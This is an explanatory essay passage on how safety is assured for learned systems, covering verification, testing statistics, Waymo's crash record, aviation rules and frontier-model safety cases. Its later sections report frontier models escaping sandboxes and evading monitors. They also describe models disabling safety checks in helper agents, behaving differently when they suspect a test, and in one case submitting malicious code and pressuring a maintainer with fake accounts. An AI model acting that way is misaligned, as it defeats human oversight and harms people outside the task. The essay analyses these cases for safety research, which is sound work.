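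For the tractor, the world model would have to cover how people move, what the camera records and how the brakes work on wet soil. The specification might limit the chance of striking a person to one in ten million per working hour. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes the alternative of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson criticises the reliance on a world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and even if they did, Dickson argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about such limits for decades. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly points out that scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does. Safety engineers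 such as Bloomfield and Rushby would rather put simpler guards around a network than wait for proofs about it.

Steve Omohundro, replying to Dickson, accepts most of these points but not the conclusion. He expects that over the next decade adversaries will become much more powerful, which would make strong guarantees more valuable, and that AI systems will become much better at mathematics. Their mathematics is already improving, but mathematical skill does not provide the missing measurements.

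A better reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact. The tractor's makers could allow for a wide range of braking distances and prove that the tractor stops in time across the whole range. Ammann wants models that represent unknown probabilities in this way, and monitors that raise an alarm when observations don't fit the model. This answers the objection about measurement much better for a tractor than for a general-purpose chatbot. The makers still have to think of every important hazard, and wider ranges make the property harder to prove.

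The research programme most closely tied to these ideas has changed direction. The British research agency ARIA backed the programme with £59 million, and Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple dropped a planned machine learning project because leading AI models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. That freed £18 million for verification tools.

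ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which combine software with physical equipment, and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme is still meant to produce tools that can handle neural controllers, but its first applications will mainly involve proofs about software that AI systems write, which is a different task from proving that those systems are safe.

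### Can AI make the proofs cheaper?

AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to write a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The organisers recorded no wrong results for it.

AI systems can now also write long machine-checked proofs. This helps most when a proof is hard to find but easy to check. One example is a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state of a system a number, somewhat like its energy. If the number keeps falling as the system moves, the system settles down. A neural network can learn a candidate function, which a verifier then has to confirm. Dalrymple adds that an AI system would find it hard to cheat a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every case, not only those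 in a test.

But AI can't shorten a proof that has no shorter form. If a verifier has to go through every case, a million times as much computation allows only about 20 more splits, because each split doubles the number of cases and 2²⁰ is about a million. The proofs for the small transformers took much less work because the researchers could exploit structure in the networks. AI researchers might find such structure in larger models too, if it exists.

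Another option is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, also a FAR.AI talk, describes an automated tool that took a network trained to add numbers and turned what it had learned into Python code. The researchers then used a verification language called Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example but concludes that provable safety is not impossible, and argues that governments should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds. The proof covers only the code, so it doesn't protect people who still run the network unless someone also proves that the two are equivalent. It is far from clear that the approach would work for tasks such as recognising a cow.

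### What should the proof say?

Even if proofs took no effort, someone would have to write down what to prove. For ACAS Xu, a property relates five numbers to an advisory. For the tractor, the property might be that the classifier reports a person whenever one is in the picture. To state this formally, someone has to define the set of all pictures that contain a person in terms of pixel values, and that definition would already do most of the classifier's job.

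Researchers avoid this problem by proving something narrower. One benchmark in the competition includes a small classifier that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. Its designers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

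In another benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network replaces the camera and generates each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers every image the second network can generate within the stated limits, but a real camera may record images outside that set.

Harms such as deception are even harder to define. ARC's approach needs a program, perhaps built from several AI models, that labels every output as catastrophic or not. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than this detector might find ways to fool it. If the model did, even an accurate estimate of how often the detector raises an alarm would underestimate how often catastrophes occur.

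Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, people will have to trust the specifications and assumptions. If the tractor's specification covers only people who are standing or walking, the tractor could run over someone lying down even if the proof is flawless. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find gaps in specifications and assumptions, and research on how to choose a specification when people disagree about acceptable risk.

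## Can testing replace understanding?

Testing avoids part of the specification problem. The tractor's makers do not have to define a person by pixel values if they can put dummies in real fields and count how often the tractor hits one. If the tractor ran for long enough without an accident, perhaps nobody would need to understand its network. Safety engineers considered this idea decades before modern deep learning and concluded that the test would take far too long for the most dangerous systems.

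### How long would the test take?

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treated a program as a black box that receives a stream of inputs and has the same small chance *p* of failing on each one. The chance that it handles *n* inputs correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

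A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second reads 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. If it fails on one input in a million, the chance that it fails during the flight is about 30%. To reduce that chance to one in a billion, the failure rate per input has to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a program that would run for about 10¹⁰ hours, on average, before failing. They calculated how long engineers should expect to wait for the first failure if they tested several copies at once.

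| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems. One failure is also too few for a good estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

Faster testing helps only with systems that act rarely. If a system received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 1.3 years. But flight control needs at least ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

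### What does understanding add?

Airliners fly safely with software that has to be extremely reliable. Regulators expect no catastrophic failure in the whole service life of all aircraft of a given type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) translates this into about one failure in 10⁹ hours. Testing for 10⁹ hours would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

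They also ask what a shorter test would show. Suppose that before the test every failure rate seems equally likely, and that *n* hours then pass without a failure. Averaging over the rates that are still plausible gives the chance that the next *m* hours will pass without a failure too:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m \text{ hours}) = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

For another *n* hours the chance is 50%. So a clean test, on its own, supports a prediction about as long as the test.

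Engineers certify airliners by examining the design as well as testing it. They identify the hazards, show that the requirements deal with them, and check that the software meets the requirements and does nothing harmful besides. Suppose this work justifies 95% confidence that the design contains no faults. There is still a 5% chance that it fails at some unknown rate λ. After *n* clean hours, the chance of a failure in the next *m* is

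$$\frac{0.05\,e^{-\lambda n}\,(1-e^{-\lambda m})}{0.95+0.05\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

A high failure rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low one is unlikely to cause a failure soon. The worst case is a rate in between, and even then the chance of failure is small.

| Evidence | No failure in the next *n* hours | No failure in the next 10*n* hours |
|---|---|---|
| *n* clean hours | 50% | 9% |
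| *n* clean hours and 95% confidence in the design | at least 98.7% | at least 96.4% |

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore estimate the gain at about a factor of ten, so *n* hours without failure support confidence in about 10*n* more. The factor is only a rule of thumb, because the chance of failure rises gradually as the predicted period gets longer.

Almost all of the improvement comes from the initial 95% confidence in the design. Anyone that confident already expected a 95% chance that the system would never fail, and the test improves on this only a little. The prediction is therefore unfounded if the initial confidence was wishful thinking.

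A factor of ten is enough to make certification practical. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough to start. Ten aircraft could complete this testing in six weeks. The first year's record then supports flying a larger fleet in the second year, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of autonomous vehicles, objects to this method when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is good reason for confidence at the start.

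Bloomfield and Rushby do not think anyone has such a reason when the component is learned. Its developers find its weights by experiment, and nobody can check millions of weights against a list of requirements. That leaves the first row of the table, and even that row applies only if the test conditions match those of actual use and stay that way.

### Guards, and what they can see

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, conclude that engineers should treat learned components as "untrusted black boxes" and have something else check them while they run. Worden also recommended such a guard.

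Some guards are easy to build. Suppose a drone flown by a neural network is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can then take over. Neither system contains a learned component, so engineers can assure both in the usual way, and the claim that the drone stays in its airspace doesn't depend on the network. The same kind of guard could keep the tractor inside its field.

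A guard that prevents the tractor from hitting people needs data on where they are. In a self-driving car, conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre leaves enough room to brake, but the check relies on a model of the surroundings, which a learned component usually builds from camera and other sensor data. If that model is missing a pedestrian, the software will allow a manoeuvre that hits them.

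Bloomfield and Rushby use a 2018 crash in Arizona to illustrate the problem. An Uber self-driving car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would probably have failed to predict it too.

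One option is a guard with its own, much simpler sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss automatic emergency braking, which can work with a radar and ordinary control software. Engineers could give strong assurance that such a system works in a narrow setting, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it does not prevent other kinds of accident, and it may brake hard when it doesn't need to and cause a rear-end collision. A similar guard on the tractor might stop for tall maize.

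They therefore suggest adding a layer in between. Suppose the main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would eventually detect an obstruction and stop the car violently. A middle layer, with a learned component of its own, could flag the object as possibly dangerous earlier and have the car change lanes. Nobody can strongly assure this middle layer, but it only has to make emergency stops rarer.

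Multiplying the failure rates of two separate systems gives their joint failure rate only if their failures are independent. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, independence would mean that both fail together once in 100 million. But some situations are hard for any system. If the second system also fails in one in a hundred of the situations where the first fails, the joint failure rate is one in a million, a hundred times worse. Butler and Finelli had raised the same problem for programs written by separate teams, and pointed out that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low rates.

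Language models are harder still to guard. Ordinary software can check some of their work, such as a computer program with a formal specification. For most office tasks, it is hard to define a correct answer, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the guard will often be another AI system. This weakens their case against trying to understand or improve the models themselves, because someone needs a reason to trust a guard that has to recognise a person or a deceptive email. The guard's job may still be easier than the original one, since a guard can detect that something is in the way without identifying it.

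### When moderate reliability is enough

Most software doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner. Bloomfield and Rushby associate "weak" assurance with failure rates around one in a thousand and "modest" assurance with one in a million. Testing can show that a system meets either rate.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

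A popular translation service could quickly collect three million trials without a theory of how its network works. Having someone check them all would be harder. The trials also have to be a random sample of real use, which Bloomfield and Rushby warn is demanding even when the claimed failure rate is one in a thousand.

### What Waymo's record shows

Some learned components now have long records in real use. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas (about 182 instead of 1,023). They also had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about 3 instead of 58).

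These figures come from the company, but they are hard to dismiss. Waymo raises the human figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Some of its cars drive empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags work in empty cars. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, supports the general finding. It also notes that companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

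The circumstances of the crashes fit the statistics. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in a bad place. In October 2025 one of its cars entered a freeway by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

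That crash, one of the most dramatic in the review, would not count against Waymo in the headline figure. The comparison includes only crashes in which something touches a Waymo, because police data on human drivers work the same way. It also leaves out freeways.

It also matters which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller (2026) rejects that comparison. Waymo says that no public data allow a proper comparison with professional drivers.

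### What the miles say about deaths

People have died in crashes involving Waymos, so the 3/*n* rule, which assumes no deaths, doesn't apply. With no deaths over 271.3 million miles, it would have put the rate of fatal crashes below 1.1 per 100 million miles. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published in January 2026, counted two fatal crashes with a Waymo present. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the motorcyclist.

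Neither death was clearly the Waymo's fault, but both count here because the human statistics also include drivers who were not at fault. With two events, the 3 in the rule becomes 6.3. Waymo had driven about 170 million miles by the end of 2025, so the upper limit was about 3.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The Argument estimates that human drivers are involved in about 1.8 fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo's record up to then was therefore compatible with a rate between roughly a tenth of the human rate and twice the human rate. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

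Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, takes one fatal crash per 100 million miles as a round figure for human drivers. Matching that rate would require 300 million miles without a death. Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week at the time, and Koopman estimated that driving that far would take about 20 years. At its early 2026 pace of about 17 million miles a month, Waymo would cover that distance in a year and a half.

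The public may expect self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, though, not just as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought even a tenfold reduction in deaths would be far from enough, and they suggest the target could be 100 or 1,000 times better than people. Waymo would need to drive 30 billion miles without a fatal crash to demonstrate a hundredfold improvement this way, which would take almost 150 years at its 2026 pace.

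*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), published in Bloomberg, argued that the question remains open. The Argument replied that researchers should judge safety by injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to count, because a car that rarely hurts anyone will probably rarely kill anyone. This inference is sensible and the best available, but it assumes that fatal accidents have much the same causes as minor ones. A network might avoid thousands of ordinary collisions and still have one rare failure that is usually deadly. To rule that out, an engineer would need to know something about how the system fails as well as how often.

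Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence for the software's safety, provided that the simulation is realistic and that the software's own deadly mistakes would resemble human ones.

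### Freeways and software updates

A system's record in one setting may be weak evidence of how it will perform in another, as events in California showed. On 11 November 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US 101. The department called such incursions an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that they had continued despite corrective steps Waymo took after similar incidents in May.

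*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) also describes a viral video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in only five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The 82% figure did not help predict these incidents because it covers only surface streets. Going from streets to freeways is a distribution shift, and freeway roadwork is a further one. The incidents would not have lowered the company's score either, because driving into a closure without hitting anyone is not a crash.

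Supporters of testing can fairly say that the regulator acted before a worker died. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of monitoring. They want engineers to track smaller failures, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian, because these happen more often than deaths and can give early warning. They cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if the repairs are imperfect. Some repairs do fail, as the one after May did.

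Waymo's 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of its software, and a new version may contain a fault that no earlier one had. Koopman's calculation assumes that this never happens, which he calls unrealistic. The problem is worse for a learned component, because retraining can change all its weights at once, whereas a programmer who edits one function usually leaves the rest of the code alone.

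Successive versions of Waymo's software share most of their design, and engineers test each one before release, so miles driven by an old version are some evidence about a new one. But to count those miles, someone has to argue that the new version resembles the old one in the ways that matter, and this argument requires some understanding of the system. Without it, each version has to start again from zero. If Waymo replaced its software every month, 17 million miles without a fatal crash would then show only that a version's fatal crash rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, ten times the human figure.

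Before each release, Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough, using a safety case and a set of tests. It uses crash statistics afterwards to check that this process works, and says they are not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer who cannot wait for rare failures might try to extrapolate from common ones. Butler and Finelli examined an early version of this idea, in which engineers repair a program each time it fails and plot how its failure rate falls. One program initially failed on 98% of inputs, and on 0.08% after six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough for flight control after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The trend would also have to hold while the failure rate fell by another eleven powers of ten.

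*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a more promising way to do this for language models. An ordinary test records only whether a model gave a harmful reply. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can calculate how likely it was to give a particular harmful reply even when it did not. When a behaviour could be worded in many ways, they can ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

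Most queries have a negligible chance of producing the harmful behaviour. But as researchers sample more queries, the highest chance they find tends to rise in a regular way, so they can extend the trend to larger samples. In the invented example below, the number of zeros in the odds falls by a third each time the sample grows tenfold.

| Queries | Highest chance of a harmful reply to any one query |
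|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 10,000 queries would probably see no harmful replies, but the first three rows would still be a warning about what a million users might encounter.

Jones and colleagues successfully forecast behaviours, including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their method improves on counting failures because it uses information from tests that the model passed. It could support a claim about the first weeks after a model's release, when the developer has tested thousands of queries and expects millions.

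The forecast is reliable only if the trend continues and users' queries resemble the tested ones. It could miss a hidden trigger like the one in the insecure-code experiments, because queries without the trigger phrase might show no trend. People who deliberately search for a harmful reply are also not a random sample of users, and a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would otherwise.

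### How aviation is adapting

Aviation has the strictest rules about understanding software, and learned components do not easily meet them. Under the principles that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers have to account for every part of a program that does not come from a requirement and show that it does no harm, which nobody can do for an individual weight in a neural network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called *learning assurance*. It aims to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the resulting system will generalise well enough for its purpose. This approach moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and training.

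| What engineers show for ordinary software | What learning assurance accepts for a learned component |
|---|---|
| Requirements say what the program must do. | Requirements also define the conditions of use, such as weather, light and types of runway. |
| Each piece of code serves a requirement. | The training data are accurate and represent all of those conditions. |
| Reviewers can follow the code. | Developers justify and record their choice of network and training method. |
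| Tests cover the requirements and the code. | Separate test data show that the network generalises and stays stable when inputs vary slightly. |
| The installed program matches the source code. | The network still behaves as it did in training once it runs on the aircraft's computer. |

EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not networks that continue to learn in service. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been drafting a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to give manufacturers and regulators an agreed process for the same kind of evidence. The draft also concentrates on networks whose training ends before they enter service, which removes one source of change. A manufacturer that retrains a network still has to renew the evidence.

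These rules require an understanding of the training process and the conditions of use, but not of the computation inside the network. They would catch many ordinary mistakes, such as training a runway detector only on photographs taken in sunshine. It is less clear how much confidence they justify. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome similar proposals for self-driving cars as good practice, but do not think they are yet an adequate basis for trusting the cars' perception. They point out that training sets are so large that another AI system often labels them, and that a network unaffected by small changes to an image may still misread it.

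Decades of safe flight support the belief that traditional certification produces software with few faults. But learned components have no comparable history, so nobody knows whether a network that passed every step of learning assurance would deserve the 95% confidence used in the earlier calculation or only 50%.

Until someone does, aviation can limit what depends on the network. Its rules already require less evidence for software whose failure would have milder consequences, and an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses putting conventional guards around components that engineers can't assure. A network might then be used to point out the runway to a pilot who can also see it, long before one is allowed to land the aircraft alone.

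## What do safety claims for today's most capable models rest on?

Aircraft designers can keep a learned component away from decisions that could kill people. But companies that build the most capable AI models sell them for almost any kind of work, so their safety arguments have to cover the model itself as well as its safeguards.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one model, released on 9 November. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by the model as low. This rating covers harm from misalignment but not misuse by criminals, which Anthropic assesses separately.

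### The eight claims

The idea of writing safety cases for such models goes back largely to 2024. *Safety Cases*, published that year by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, describes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent one, that the model could cause one but wouldn't, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

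Anthropic's argument mainly uses the first three. The company set it out in August in its *Risk Report* (2026) and updates it in the *system card*, a long technical document that accompanies each new model. Eight claims support the overall rating.

| Claim | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. | Limits of ability |
| 2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low. | Behavioural tests and records of use |
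| 3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely. | Past experience, knowledge of training, behavioural tests and some study of internals |
| 4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. | Behavioural tests in enough contexts |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. | Monitoring and restrictions |
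| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment. | Monitoring and restrictions |
| 7. The company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could arise. | Expert judgement |
| 8. The risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose is low. | Security of the training process |

Most of these claims draw on more than one kind of evidence, and Anthropic does not sort them by kind. The safeguards include sandboxes (isolated computing environments), programs that block suspicious actions, reviews of code changes, and monitors that search records of the model's work afterwards.

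The claims fit together as a sum over three kinds of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive, and unknown but limited to some contexts. For each kind,

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{present}) \times \text{harm attempted} \times P(\text{safeguards fail})$$

Known misalignment is certainly present, so Anthropic has to show that it is mild and that safeguards would contain it. Anthropic has only moderate confidence that its safeguards would contain pervasive hidden misalignment, so its argument there depends almost entirely on such misalignment being very unlikely. The company spends about twelve pages on Claim 3 and less than one on Claim 6.

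Claim 1 matters to all the others because a model with covert capabilities could pass the tests behind Claims 2 to 4 and evade the monitors behind Claims 5 and 6. Covert capabilities are, roughly, abilities to do harm without anyone noticing.

### How much depends on knowledge of training?

An understanding of deep learning could contribute most to Claim 3. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. Experience with its earlier models and the alignment assessment of the new ones each support the conclusion that severe hidden misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with training processes that researchers designed to produce misalignment, and an examination of the processes Anthropic used to train these models, each support only "somewhat unlikely".

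So knowledge of training is part of the argument, but the weaker part. None of the eight claims is a prediction from learning mechanics or a bound from statistical learning theory.

Four moderate lines of evidence can together make a strong case if they fail independently. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a misaligned model would look safe 30% of the time on each of the two stronger lines and 50% of the time on each of the two weaker ones. It would look safe on all four 2.25% of the time. But the two stronger lines, experience with earlier models and the new assessment, presumably rely partly on the same kinds of test. If they always failed together, the figure would rise to 7.5%. Anthropic gives its conclusions in words, so readers can't tell how much overlap it has allowed for.

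### What the tests found

Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2, when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, and 39% for Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a lower tendency to escape.

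The rate was less than a twelfth of Mythos 5's, which is good evidence that something changed. The test is better for comparing the models than for estimating the rate in ordinary use, because customers don't normally run a model in a sandbox that someone has deliberately weakened to test it.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models.

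The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated actions, which is consistent with the 3.1% figure. Mythos 5.2 seems much less likely than Mythos 5 to leave its sandbox without being asked, but better than its predecessors at leaving undetected when asked. The first difference supports Claim 2, and the second weakens Claim 1.

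Records of ordinary use are valuable because they show how a model behaves outside staged tests. For Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and sometimes starting helper agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. Monitoring found no strategic deception over long periods.

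However, such a record includes only what the monitors notice. In the same document, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without being detected. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Arguments from inability are getting weaker

In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require the model to work very reliably for a long time while evading detection, but less reassurance about other harms. The strong reassurance rested on an argument from inability, since a model that keeps making mistakes can hardly carry out a long secret plan.

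That argument weakens as models become more capable. Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for a proof checker in 30 hours. Formalising a long proof differs from carrying out a secret plan, partly because a proof checker reports errors that a scheming model would have to notice on its own. But a developer can no longer assume that a leading model would lose its way in a long task.

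Another important limit was that models had to write out their steps to solve hard problems, so monitors could read those steps. AISI measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without writing out any steps. Before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes.

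Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on request, not how often they hide anything in practice.

AISI had expected some of this. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

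Monitoring still works well when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI, for example, caught agents trying to tamper with their own logs, and the agents' written reasoning was transparent in those cases. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, which makes it difficult to quantify Claims 5 and 6.

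### When a model suspects a test

The main threat to the behavioural evidence is that models can recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one set of pre-release runs in which, in 96% of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

Failure-rate estimates assume that trials are a fair sample of real use. That assumption fails if the model can tell a trial from real use and acts on the difference. Let *a* be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. Then

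$$\text{measured rate} = a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_u$$

where *r_s* is how often it misbehaves when it is suspicious and *r_u* is how often it misbehaves when it isn't. Take the extreme case of a model that is suspicious in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those. A measured rate of 3.1% would then mean that it misbehaved in 77.5% of the other runs. More trials would make the 3.1% more precise without bringing it any closer to the rate that matters.

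This calculation combines figures from two different tests, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2's behavior differs nearly that much between tests and real use. A model can also consider whether a situation is a test without concluding that it is one. A careful model might raise the possibility and then do exactly what it would have done anyway.

So the size of *r_u* − *r_s* matters more than the 96%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic has told readers little about it. The company had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts from its behavioural audit, and a judge model scored them. The model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But according to cheema, Anthropic offers almost no estimate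 of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

An experiment published in 2025 by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows that suspecting a test can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. When the researchers edited OpenAI models' written reasoning to remove signs that a model suspected a test, the rate of covert rule-breaking rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such signs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Suspicion therefore explained part of the good behaviour, but far from all of it.

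Models can also suspect that they are being tested without showing it in their output. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* describes an attempt to translate the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into words. The translations showed unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding tests, compared with under 1% of normal use. If these figures are right, the model could often distinguish tests from normal use.

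### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

Models that recognise a test do not always behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

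The institute then repeated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The results were similar for models from other companies, though Mythos 5 stood out.

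Järviniemi and colleagues rightly recommend against excusing bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought nobody could get hurt. They reason that a model that convinces itself on poor evidence that a situation is fake may do the same in real use. Bad behaviour is therefore strong evidence of a problem even when the model suspects a test, though good behaviour in that case is only weak evidence of safety.

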